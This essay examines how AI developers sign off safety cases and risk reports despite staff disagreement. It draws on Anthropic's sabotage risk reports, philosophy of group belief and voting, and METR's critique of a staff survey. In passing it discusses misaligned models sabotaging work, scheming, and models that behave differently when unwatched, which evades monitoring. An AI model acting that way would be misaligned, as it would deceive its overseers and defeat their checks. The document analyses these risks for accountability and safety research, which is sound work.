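# How AI developers sign off safety cases that their staff do not all endorse

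## Safety cases, risk reports and the people behind them

A safety case is a document that sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and aviation industries have written safety cases for decades, and some of the companies that build the most capable AI models have recently begun to write similar documents. The company publishes the document under its own name, but the people who drafted, reviewed and approved it may hold slightly different views. Some may think the risk is higher or lower than the published estimate, and others may think nobody can estimate it yet. The company still has to decide whether to sign, and what readers may take its signature to mean.

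### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and identifies four parts of a safety case. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. The arguments are claims that, if true, together imply that the system meets the objectives. The evidence supports these claims, and the scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly otherwise. The safety case must conclude that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so proof that the developer ran all the recommended tests is not enough.

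Buhl and colleagues sketch an example of a safety case, without claiming that such a case would be sound. A developer wants to open a model to anyone with a free online account. Its objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The central claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, which people in the field call an inability argument. To support it, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, or red lines, and argues that the model crosses none of them. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside testers who attacked the model, and the expert consultation that set the red lines. The scope of the case includes a margin for one year of expected improvement in prompting and tools. Once progress has used up that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case.

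Two careful colleagues could accept every test result in that example and still disagree about the conclusion. One might think the list of red lines is incomplete, while the other might suspect that the model failed a test because the testers prompted it badly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one published AI template for resting a claim directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough. Most of the judgement goes into that argument, so staff are most likely to disagree about it.

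Feakins and colleagues trace the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In several industries, a regulator must now approve the safety case before licensing a facility. Work on a traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, but the researchers say AI developers tend to start making the safety argument once the model exists. Anyone who signs that late is partly vouching for training decisions that other people made months earlier. The researchers also warn of "paper safety", the field's term for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision.

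### Policies, system cards and risk reports

Three other kinds of document overlap with the safety case. One is the frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules on which risks it assesses, what safeguards it applies and who decides. It covers the whole organisation, while a safety case covers one system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary policy of this type that took effect in July. Buhl and colleagues point out that complying with such a policy does not amount to a safety case, because the developer would also have to explain why compliance keeps the risk acceptable.

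A system card accompanies a new model and mostly reports how the model performed and behaved in tests. Staff who disagree about how dangerous the model is can often still endorse its system card, because endorsing it mostly means accepting the test results.

A risk report sets out the evidence on how much risk a developer's models pose, but it need not conclude that they are safe enough. Under its current policy, Anthropic undertakes to go beyond describing capabilities in these reports by explaining how capabilities, safeguards and threat models (the specific ways a model might do harm) fit together, assessing the overall risk, and giving its reasoning on whether the benefits justify that risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the policy, welcomes the added transparency but cautions that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

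### How Anthropic made its pilot report

The first full example published with an account of how it was made is Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, released on October 28, 2025. Anthropic (2025) argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that the model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Google DeepMind has also written a safety case, which argues that a model lacks the ability to scheme against its developer, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is an outside examination of it. But Anthropic has disclosed far more about who wrote, reviewed and disputed its document, so most of the public information is about how one company works.

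The announcement in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) credits the main report to Samuel R. Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky. It credits the internal review, a written critique by employees who had not written the report, to Daniel M. Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who wrote it for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the external review.

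The work took about six months. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that most of the last several months were spent gathering information, such as who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. This meant talking to hundreds of people. Many of them presumably supplied a fact about their own part of the company and never formed a view on the conclusion it helped to support.

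The team had first hoped to make three largely separate arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that staff would catch it if it tried. Bowman says this did not quite work with current models. The team instead defended what he calls "a few dozen little claims" and combined them separately for each of nine pathways to harm, ranging from deliberately poor work on safety research to distorted advice inside governments. This makes disagreement harder to describe, because a colleague could reject several of the small claims and still accept the conclusion, or reject the conclusion over a single claim.

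Anthropic completed its primary draft on August 20 and finalised the text on October 26, after several rounds of revision with both review teams. It redacted some passages from the public version but gave the full text to both teams and its wider technical staff. It later gave the same internal groups the full text of its report on Claude Opus 4.6. A fair number of employees could therefore compare the complete argument with their own opinion of the risk. The announcement covers the views of the report team and the reviewers, but not those of the wider staff.

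### Who can vouch for what

Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which a developer produces the safety case, an internal or external party reviews it, and a decision-maker acts on it. The company is a fourth party, because outsiders will hold the company, rather than any employee, to the published text.

Authors can vouch for their own reasoning and their reading of the evidence they received, but not at first hand for everything their colleagues told them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recounts, with no suggestion of bad faith, that Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, then investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.

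Reviewers can vouch for what they saw and how they judged it on a given date. METR listed the nonpublic material it received and said it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. It also said its verdict applied to the October 26 version. Internal reviewers can usually see more than outsiders, but they work for the company whose document they are criticising.

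The approver is the person or body with authority to sign off, which means formally adopting the case on the company's behalf and recording that decision. Approvers can truthfully state that they had this authority, considered the case and its reviews, and judged the case good enough for the decision being made. They may well know less about the model than any of the authors. The pilot's announcement credits authors and internal reviewers but no approver. Two footnotes in the report mention a possible "re-approval" for much stronger future models, so presumably someone approved the original.

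An organisational position is a claim that a company has adopted through its own procedure and that it will act on and answer for. An individual assessment is what one person believes about the same claim, given the evidence that person has seen. The two can differ without anyone lying, provided that readers can tell which one they are reading.

### A risk report on which no decision depended

Bowman and colleagues explain that Anthropic chose the name "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that the company had reached some predetermined level of risk, when they were only describing the level they saw. Bowman added in his talk that in other fields "safety case" tends to imply exact methods of assessment based on decades of frequency statistics, and that AI safety has nothing comparable yet.

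Some people still use the term "safety case" despite the report's weaker name. Bowman's own talk has "safety case" in its title, and a footnote in the report refers to "this safety case". *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, by an outside reader, described the report as the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case". The term is partly fair, because Anthropic argues in the report that its models of summer 2025 "do not pose a significant risk" of this kind. The weaker name lowers the standard of proof that the company claims to have met, but the report still reaches a conclusion that an employee could reject.

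Anthropic also described the report as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy. A load-bearing case is one on which a decision depends. The policy then in force called for an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a certain threshold of ability in AI research, and Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not cross it. The model had in any case been on the market since May. (The company applies the same term to single claims, and ends the report with a table of load-bearing claims and the events that would cast doubt on each.)

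This status limits how much the pilot can show about disagreement. Colleagues can differ more easily over a document when no launch depends on it. Nobody in the pilot had to decide whether an unresolved objection was serious enough to stop a release, as someone would have if a release date had depended on the document.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and later that month made risk reports a requirement of its policy. Anthropic said it made the commitment because it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the research threshold, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Informed staff are likely to disagree about such assessments.

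### Publishing without consensus

In the pilot report, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the pathways were well enough understood to "reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". Bowman and colleagues added that the core team did not endorse every concern in the two reviews, and that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements. They thought it prudent to publish anyway, "rather than delaying to await consensus on potentially thorny empirical and conceptual questions". Both reviews endorsed the overall assessment of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

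Part of that agreement may come from the wording. If one employee puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred thousand and another puts it at one in a hundred million, both could sign a sentence calling the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". Under a numerical objective, such as the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues of one in ten million, the first employee would have to conclude that the case had failed and the second that it had succeeded.

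The word "we" has a similar effect. In "our terms of service", Anthropic can only mean the company, but when it writes "we are moderately confident" that Opus 4 has no consistent dangerous goals, it describes a degree of belief, which belongs to people. An outsider can't tell whether all four authors happened to share that level of confidence, whether it was a compromise between them, or whether it was the view of an executive who approved the text.

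When a company's staff disagree about a safety case, the company's signature might be a summary of what its experts believe. Or it might record a decision to treat the claim as settled for some purpose and to answer for the consequences, whatever each expert believes. A regulator or customer who relies on the document would want to know which the company has offered, because an employee's private doubt would make the summary false but would not invalidate the decision.

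## What a company asserts when it signs a safety case

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can honestly state what they do not believe, and whether a group can believe anything. They wrote mostly about juries, building projects and physics papers, but their distinctions help separate a signature that reports what a company's experts believe from one that records a decision.

### Belief and acceptance

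The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). On his account, believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true when you consider it. Accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise when you decide what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. People can choose what to accept, though they usually can't choose what to believe. Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, give the example of a trial lawyer who believes his client is guilty but does not accept it while he writes his closing argument.

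Cohen thought that organisations accept premises and pursue goals but have no beliefs, because they have no feelings. He took talk of a nation believing something as a figurative way of saying that most of its members or official representatives believe it. On his account, a company that signs a safety case has literally only accepted it, but people who hear that "the company believes" the model is safe may well conclude that most of its experts believe this.

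Someone who accepts a claim also commits to treating as true whatever they concede follows from it (McKaughan and Elliott 2015, restating Cohen). If a company accepts that its monitoring covers only its own servers and that some customers run the model elsewhere, it has also accepted that it would miss whatever the model does there, even if nobody wrote that down.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, added that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another. In one of his examples, a man is planning a large construction project, and his subcontractors can give him only a range of likely costs. He assumes that each will charge the top of the range when deciding whether he can afford to do everything at once. He would reason differently if someone offered him a bet on the actual total. He accepts the high figure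 without believing it because running out of money would be much worse than having some left over.

In Bratman's example, the man with the building project assumes the worst to protect himself. An approver who accepts that a model is safe while privately doubting it is assuming the best at other people's risk. The example therefore doesn't support signing a reassuring conclusion that one doubts. It would support a company that assumed its model was more dangerous than most of its staff believed, and built its safeguards accordingly.

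Bratman also describes someone whose close friend is accused of a terrible crime. Loyalty might make it reasonable to take the friend's innocence for granted when planning a dinner party, but not when sitting on the jury. Similarly, a product manager booking a venue for the launch can take it for granted that the safety case will pass, but the approver deciding whether it passes can't.

Paglieri, in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, argues that acceptance is not a separate state of mind, because ordinary beliefs and goals explain all of these examples. The man with the building project is cautious because he believes that very high costs are possible and wants to avoid financial trouble. If Paglieri is right, "the company accepts that the model is safe" is shorthand for some beliefs about the risk combined with some goals, one of which may be to launch on time, and a regulator could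 reasonably ask about both.

### Whether a company can believe something

The simplest theory of group belief, which philosophers call the summative account, is that a group believes something if all or most of its members do. It fits safety cases badly because most employees of a large developer have never studied the evidence and may have no opinion. Counting only the experts would help, but someone would then have to decide who they are.

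Margaret Gilbert rejects the summative account altogether. In one of her examples, Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees out of politeness. When a third person grumbles about the weather, Karen replies that "we" think it's a lovely day. Gilbert and Pilchman argue that Karen is right about what she and Joe believe as a pair, whatever either of them privately thinks.

Gilbert's theory is that a group believes something when its members have jointly committed to believe it "as a body". Roughly, they commit to speaking and acting together as a single believer would. No member can withdraw alone, and members are entitled to rebuke anyone who breaks the commitment. When they speak for the group, they have to keep to what Gilbert and Pilchman call "the company line", but they can still say they personally doubt it. Members can give a leader the authority to commit them all, even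 to things they haven't heard about yet.

This account describes what happens after a sign-off fairly well. An employee who presents the safety case to a regulator owes it to her colleagues not to contradict the case in the company's name, but she remains free to hold a different view. The account also shows that the commitment proves little about the model. Gilbert and Pilchman mention that people may join in because they want to end the discussion or are deferring to someone more powerful. They add that people with no prior opinion are likely to come to believe whatever they have committed to saying, which is a good reason to ask staff for their views before the company signs.

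Several philosophers reply that what Gilbert calls belief is really acceptance. Unlike belief, they say, acceptance is voluntary, doesn't come in degrees, and aims at usefulness rather than truth. Gilbert answers with the example of six strangers on a train who agree that their compartment is stuffy. They became a group by agreeing, so no group existed beforehand that could have chosen to accept anything. A company exists before it signs a safety case, and it signs deliberately, so her answer doesn't rule out calling a sign-off acceptance. Gilbert and Pilchman also imagine a philosophy department with low morale whose members resolve that they need to believe their department is one of the best in the world. A company with a launch date could similarly talk itself into believing its safety case.

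The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has objected that theories like Gilbert's make it too hard for a group to lie. A tobacco company's directors might all know that smoking kills but agree to maintain that it is harmless. If their agreement is enough to make "smoking is harmless" the company's belief, the company is sincere when it advertises its cigarettes as harmless. Lackey concludes that a group's beliefs must depend partly on what the relevant members actually believe. She allows an authorised spokesperson to assert things on a group's behalf, so a company can speak through an approver. But if the approver and experts all think the model is dangerous, the company cannot make its safety claim sincere by having them agree to maintain it.

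Christian List and Philip Pettit approach the problem by looking at how groups are organised. In *Collective Wisdom*, List writes that a group can be an agent only if it has some structure for forming collective judgements, such as a voting procedure or a deliberation protocol, through which it can deliver a joint report. An expert panel or a court has such a structure, unlike a random crowd of pedestrians. On this view, a company's position is whatever its procedure produces, so a claim that a vice-president inserted the night before publication would count as the company's position only if the procedure gave the vice-president that power. The procedure can produce a position that few participants hold.

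### Why scientists may publish what they do not believe

Scientists fairly often put forward conclusions they doubt, and Dang and Bright (2021) argue in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* that they are right to do so. Their main example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who published a series of papers between 1907 and 1912 arguing that X-rays and gamma rays consist mainly of particles of matter. The theory was false, and experiments by his rival Charles Barkla already counted against it. In 1910 Bragg admitted in a private letter that he thought it only the best model available and had no right to claim more. An experiment in 1912 settled the matter against him by showing that X-rays could be diffracted. In 1915 he won a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of the same research.

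Dang and Bright think Bragg did nothing wrong, because scientists divide their labour. Bragg worked with high-energy X-rays, which seemed to behave like particles, and Barkla with lower-energy ones, which seemed to behave like waves. Both had to publish before anyone could work out why their results differed. If each had waited until the total evidence favoured his own theory, physics would have progressed more slowly.

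Dang and Bright's second argument is about good faith. Scientists who know the history of their field know that many published findings turn out to be false, and some will therefore doubt their own. A rule that authors must believe their conclusions would exclude these well-informed people or require them to ignore what they know. Dang and Bright instead propose a norm based on what an author would be justified in believing given only the new study, properly conducted, and the literature that the field expects an author to consult.

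Most of this does not apply to a safety case that a company uses to justify a deployment. Dang and Bright restrict their argument to claims that scientists address to other scientists. They explicitly exclude statements to policy-makers, such as the IPCC's assessment reports on climate change, which they hold to a different standard. A safety case is much closer to an IPCC report than to one of Bragg's papers, because people will act on it. When Bragg was wrong, other physicists ran more experiments, but if an approver is wrong about a model, the correction may come only after the model has caused harm. Outside critics are also usually worse placed than Barkla was, since they may lack the full text of the safety case and the means to repeat the tests.

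The proposed norm would also be too weak for an approver. Suppose the evidence in the document supports the conclusion, but the approver has heard from the security team that a monitoring system was down for a month. She has to count that against the case even if the document doesn't mention it. *‘Holding’ And ‘Endorsing’ Claims In The Course Of Scientific Activities* (2015) likewise distinguishes endorsing a claim from accepting it in Cohen's sense, and discusses the implications for public policy and scientists' responsibilities.

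Dang and Bright's reasoning works better inside the company. An engineer can write the strongest possible memo for or against a claim without believing it, as long as her colleagues know she is doing this. The argument about good faith also applies here. A company that required contributors to be confident in the whole safety case would lose the staff who know most about how such documents go wrong.

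### Thirty claims at 97 percent

A careful author may also be unable to believe that a long document is entirely correct, because the small chances of error in its individual statements add up. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that it must contain some errors. Each of her beliefs is reasonable, but they cannot all be true. This became known as the preface paradox.

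Suppose a safety case makes thirty claims, each independent of the others, and its author is 97 percent confident in each. The probability that all thirty are true is 0.97^30, or about 40 percent. She can sincerely assert each claim and still think that at least one of them is probably false. To be 97 percent confident that all thirty are true, she would need to be about 99.9 percent confident in each.

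Belief and acceptance have different consequences here. She is highly confident in each claim, but not that all thirty are true. If the company accepts all thirty as premises, however, it also accepts that they are all true, since that follows from them. It would then be treating as settled something that its best-informed author thinks is probably false.

How much this matters depends on the structure of the argument. If the conclusion needs every claim to be true, a 40 percent chance is far too low. But developers often rely on overlapping safeguards. Suppose the thirty claims form ten groups of three, one group for each way the model might cause harm. Each claim is that a particular safeguard would work, and any one working safeguard in a group is enough to prevent that harm. The probability that all three fail is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or about 3 in 100,000, so the chance that every group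 has at least one working safeguard is above 99.9 percent. The author can therefore be almost certain of the conclusion while believing there is only a 40 percent chance that all thirty claims are true.

This comfort depends on the safeguards failing independently, and they often won't. For example, all three safeguards in a group might assume that the model behaves the same way when it knows that nobody is watching. Suppose each safeguard still fails 3 percent of the time, but that 3 percent includes a 1 percent chance that a shared mistake disables the whole group. The chance of a group failing rises from about 3 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. With ten such groups, each with its own shared weakness, the chance that the conclusion holds falls to about 90 percent, even though no individual claim has become less likely.

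Correlated errors have the opposite effect on the chance that all thirty claims are true. If the claims were always either all true or all false, that chance would rise from 40 to 97 percent. A staff member who says she is "97 percent confident in each claim" has therefore told the approver very little about the conclusion. The approver also needs to know which claims back each other up and whether one mistake could invalidate several of them. The numbers are invented, but the same applies to a document like Anthropic's pilot report, which contains dozens of small claims.

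### Three approvers and two premises

A panel can have trouble even with two claims. Suppose a company asks three people to decide whether to approve a model. They agree that they should approve it only if two claims are both true. P is that testing would have revealed any dangerous goals, and Q is that monitoring would catch harm in time.

| | P: testing would have revealed dangerous goals | Q: monitoring would catch harm in time | Approve? |
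|---|---|---|---|
| Approver A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approver B | Yes | No | No |
| Approver C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three approvers is consistent. But the panel as a whole accepts that testing was good enough and that monitoring is good enough, and still refuses the approval that these two claims were supposed to justify.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. Pettit generalised it under the name "discursive dilemma", and Mongin (2018) notes in *Judgment Aggregation* that it applies to expert committees as well as courts. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit says a group can either debate the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. The panel above would block the model if it voted on the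 conclusion, but approve it if it voted on the premises.

A better voting rule will not solve this problem. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, report their earlier proof that no procedure satisfying certain minimal conditions always produces consistent group judgements. A company therefore has to choose a voting method, and it should do so before anyone knows how the votes will fall. Otherwise whoever runs the meeting can pick the method that gives the answer they want. Mongin points out that the two voting methods always agree when there is only one judge, so a company with a single approver avoids this particular difficulty. A company with several approvers could instead combine their probabilities, but that raises different problems.

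Voting on the premises suits a document that has to give reasons, because the company can publish an argument in which each step has the support of a majority of the panel. If approvers B and C instead outvote A on the conclusion, the company can't say what was wrong with the safety case, because a majority accepted each of its claims. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) find that, when a group wants to be right about its reasons as well as its decision, voting on the premises tracks the truth better than any other procedure that meets their conditions. They warn that it isn't always easy to implement. In a safety case with several dozen claims, someone would first have to decide which ones to put to a vote.

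However, a safety panel should consider how much harm each kind of error could do, not just how often it is right. Suppose each approver judges each claim correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. If both claims are true, a vote on the premises approves the model about 80 percent of the time, and a vote on the conclusion about 70 percent. If testing was good enough but monitoring is not, a vote on the premises wrongly approves the model about 9 percent of the time, and a vote on the conclusion about 7 percent. If a wrong approval could kill people and a wrong refusal delays the model by a few months, the extra caution of a vote on the conclusion may well be worth the lost accuracy.

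If no launch depends on a risk report, as with Anthropic's pilot, the report mainly needs to give the right reasons, so votes on each claim would be more informative than a single vote on the conclusion.

A company that approves a model by voting on the premises also has to describe the result carefully. "Our panel approved the safety case" would be accurate, but most people would take it to mean that a majority of the panel thought the model was safe enough, when two of the three members thought it was not.

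### When signing without belief is honest

Whether such a signature is honest depends on how the company words its claims, what the approver believes, and what the company leaves out.

Suppose a drafter doubts four of the thirty claims, but the approver agrees with the company's statement that it "has reviewed the evidence and judges the risk to be very low". The drafter has not lied by helping to write the document, because nobody has attributed that judgement to her. If the company instead writes that "our researchers are confident that the risk is very low", it is describing what particular people believe, and the statement is false if enough of them share her doubts. "We are confident" is also false when it appears above a list of authors who are not confident. A company can usually avoid such false claims by naming the body that made the judgement.

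Unlike the drafter, the approver has to vouch for the conclusion. She does not need to believe all thirty claims, and given the arithmetic she probably shouldn't. But if the company publishes the conclusion that the risk is very low, she should believe it. If she doesn't, the company can still honestly publish a weaker statement, for example that it has decided to proceed on the assumption that the risk is low and that its approver remains unsure. Few companies would want to publish that statement with a launch announcement, and their reluctance is a fair sign that they should not launch on that basis.

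A harder case is an approver who thinks the evidence supports the conclusion but still feels dread. Dang and Bright cite Lackey's view that people may properly assert something they don't believe if believing it would be reasonable and they assert it for that reason. On this view, the approver could sign. But an experienced engineer's unease is sometimes evidence, so she should first try to find its cause. If she can trace it to a gap in the argument, the conclusion is no longer reasonable to believe.

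A company can also mislead people when the approver is sincere and every sentence is accurate. Suppose the head of monitoring has told the approver that her team would probably miss a slow attempt at sabotage. The approver disagrees in good faith, and the company publishes its claim that monitoring is adequate without mentioning her warning. A customer would naturally assume that the people who run the monitoring agree. The company need not publish every employee's doubts, but it should disclose a contrary judgement when the person holding it is well placed to know, the safety case depends on the disputed claim, and a reader would probably rely on the case less after learning of the disagreement. A company can pass the courts' tests for misleading opinions and still leave its readers with a false impression.

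Some people will think this is too generous. When a company tells the public that its model is safe enough, the public assumes that the people who know the model believe it. Few readers will study a paragraph about the approval procedure, and those who do may not understand it. If the people who know the model don't believe the assurance, it misleads the public however many committees approved it. Gilbert's theory strengthens this objection, because a group that speaks as a single believer would is bound to look like one.

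This argument is right about the conclusion, which is why the approver should have to believe it. It is less convincing as a demand that everyone involved in the safety case believe every claim in it. No careful person could sign a long safety case on those terms, so companies would get overconfident signatories or wording so vague that anybody could agree to it. Besides the writers' sincerity, readers also rely on the evidence, on the reviewers having seen it, and on the company being accountable for the result.

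People understand that a defence lawyer who argues that her client is innocent may not believe it, because they know what her job is. Safety cases for AI are too new for the public to have a similar understanding of them, so a company that means less than "we believe this" has to say so in the conclusion, where people will see it.

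## Collecting staff judgements before the company takes a position

A company should ask its staff how risky they think a model is before it states its own view. Once colleagues have written in a draft report that the risk is "very low", an engineer who would have written 3 percent has to decide whether to contradict them. Someone with no opinion will probably adopt the one in the draft. The company may then mistake answers that repeat its own estimate for independent support.

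Jan Lorenz and colleagues found a mild version of this effect in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts such as the population density of Switzerland, and let them revise their answers several times. When the students could see one another's guesses, the guesses moved closer together and the students grew more confident, but the group got no closer to the truth. The students had no manager present and no launch date to meet, so the effect is probably stronger inside a company.

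### Greenblatt's argument for risk reports

Writing a safety case may bias the researchers who do it in the same way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that the task puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He thinks AI companies make this worse, because a company very likely wouldn't stop if its researchers failed to make a good case, and because it would press them to make the company look as good as possible. Researchers in that position have little reason to look for evidence that the model is unsafe.

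Greenblatt would rather have companies publish a risk report that sets out the strongest arguments on both sides. It would include interviews with employees about the risks they see and the capabilities they expect. It would also cover incidents, including security breaches and misbehaviour by models, and say whether the company had kept its own commitments and where the evidence is too thin to rule a risk out. Greenblatt would accept a report that never states how high the risk is. He argues that informed people disagree so much about powerful AI that collecting the evidence is more useful than defending one conclusion from it.

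Greenblatt suggests that, ideally, the report would be written by an outside team instead of employees. Its members would be publicly identifiable and have no financial ties to the company. They would work inside the company with the same access as employees but would not answer to its managers. At companies with stronger safety teams, he isn't sure that outsiders would do much better than staff. He also concedes that employees might trust the outsiders less, and that a company might share less information internally if it expected anything alarming to end up in the report. That would be a serious drawback, because the report depends on what people are willing to tell interviewers.

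The nonprofit METR has partly done this. For its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it assessed risks from developers' internal use of AI under agreements that gave the companies no right to approve the publication. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

Greenblatt also considers the objection that developers should have to show that their models are safe, and that a report that merely collects evidence relieves them of this burden of proof. The evidence will probably be sparse, and companies can hide whatever looks bad or avoid looking for it. When evidence is lacking, people who expect a safety case will conclude that the company can't argue for safety, which sounds like a reason to pause, while people who expect a risk report will conclude that nobody has found a compelling risk, which sounds like a reason to go ahead.

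Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs with developers, but he argues that demanding safety cases will mostly produce bad ones, and that "the safety case was poorly done" is too weak a complaint to make anyone stop. He also expects the demand to make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. He still wants developers to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and he thinks it plausible that they should write a safety case and include it in the risk report, where others can criticise it.

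Greenblatt's reply depends on a prediction about how companies and the public will behave, which could be wrong. The burden-of-proof argument is much stronger in nuclear power, where regulators can refuse a licence and so don't need public outrage to act on a poor safety case. AI developers mostly work under a voluntary system in which no regulator has that power, so his pessimism is more plausible there.

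Much of the harm that worries Greenblatt comes from the order in which a company does the work, although the two sides are arguing about which document to publish. A company can collect its staff's estimates with a neutral question, file them, and only then ask someone to write the best case for safety. The company still has to prove its case, but the people who know the model have already said what they think by then. But a company can ask a slanted question even when nobody is writing a safety case, as one of Anthropic's surveys of its own staff shows.

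### Sixteen employees and one threshold

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's policy called for extra safeguards once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company had used automated tests to show that its models fell short of this threshold. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of these tests, so they could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it now relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its technical staff to determine whether the model met the threshold.

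Anthropic asked staff whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act on its own). It had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models in earlier surveys, but this time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. It explained that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, while people who seldom use a model can't judge it well.

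Eleven of the 16 said such a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 of 16.

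Anthropic had good reason to ask, because counting two people's votes together is meaningless if they understand "drop-in replacement" differently. But it describes no similar conversation with the 11 who said no, some of whom may have been thinking of a harder threshold, such as replacing a very good researcher. A company that checks only the alarming answers corrects misunderstandings that raised their number but misses those that lowered it.

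Anthropic also had less need for a count of zero yes answers than it may have thought. It had not set in advance how many yes answers would mean that a model had crossed the threshold, and said only that it would broadly expect many, from most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 arguably falls short of that. Anthropic could have reported the first answers, explained the follow-up, and still argued that the model was below the threshold. It more or less did so in the system card, where it also wrote that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

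Anthropic gave fewer caveats when it reported the result again. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published later that month, said that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold. The report referred readers to the system card but did not repeat the participants' first answers. In the same chapter, Anthropic said it had no consensus on how likely a catastrophe from automated research was, though it concluded that the risk from its current models was very low.

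### What METR found in the questionnaire

Anthropic showed METR the survey questions, and several of METR's criticisms concern their wording. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic told staff at the start of the questionnaire that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was acceptable to mention the survey's purpose, but that these phrases may plausibly have nudged staff towards understating the model's capabilities. This is close to what Greenblatt feared, although the survey was mainly meant to inform a decision about the threshold, not to support a safety case.

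METR considered the response options a more serious problem. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been 0 of 16 even if every employee had put the chance of replacement at 40 percent. Such answers cannot establish the risk report's conclusion that the danger was very low.

METR (2026) pointed out that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five strongly, but it had seen only summaries. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called the result a miscount because Anthropic had treated a missing response as a negative one. The accurate count would be 15 people who put the chance below 50 percent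 after follow-up and one who did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

METR treated the sample size as a minor issue. If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff and all had said no from the start, the share of all technical staff who would say yes could still be as high as 17 percent, with 95 percent confidence, because 0.83^16 is about 0.05. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would not address the 50 percent option or make the employees' opinions correct.

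METR doubts that people can judge the effect of AI on their own work. In its randomised trial, experienced open-source developers using tools from early 2025 took 19 percent longer when they were allowed AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. Sixteen Anthropic employees estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. In Anthropic's separate research on how its staff use Claude, they reported a 50 percent gain. The trial's result may not hold for current tools, which are much better, but the wide range of the 16 estimates suggests that the employees were either doing very different jobs or measuring productivity in very different ways.

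METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording, and a description of how much access each person had to the model and for how long. It also wanted either an option such as "below 1 percent" or a blank space for writing in any percentage. It accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

### The next survey

Two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 18 people for Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. Anthropic reported that one of the 18 thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and that four gave it a 50 percent chance of becoming one with three months of scaffolding work. The company said it suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had before, but it had not held one this time.

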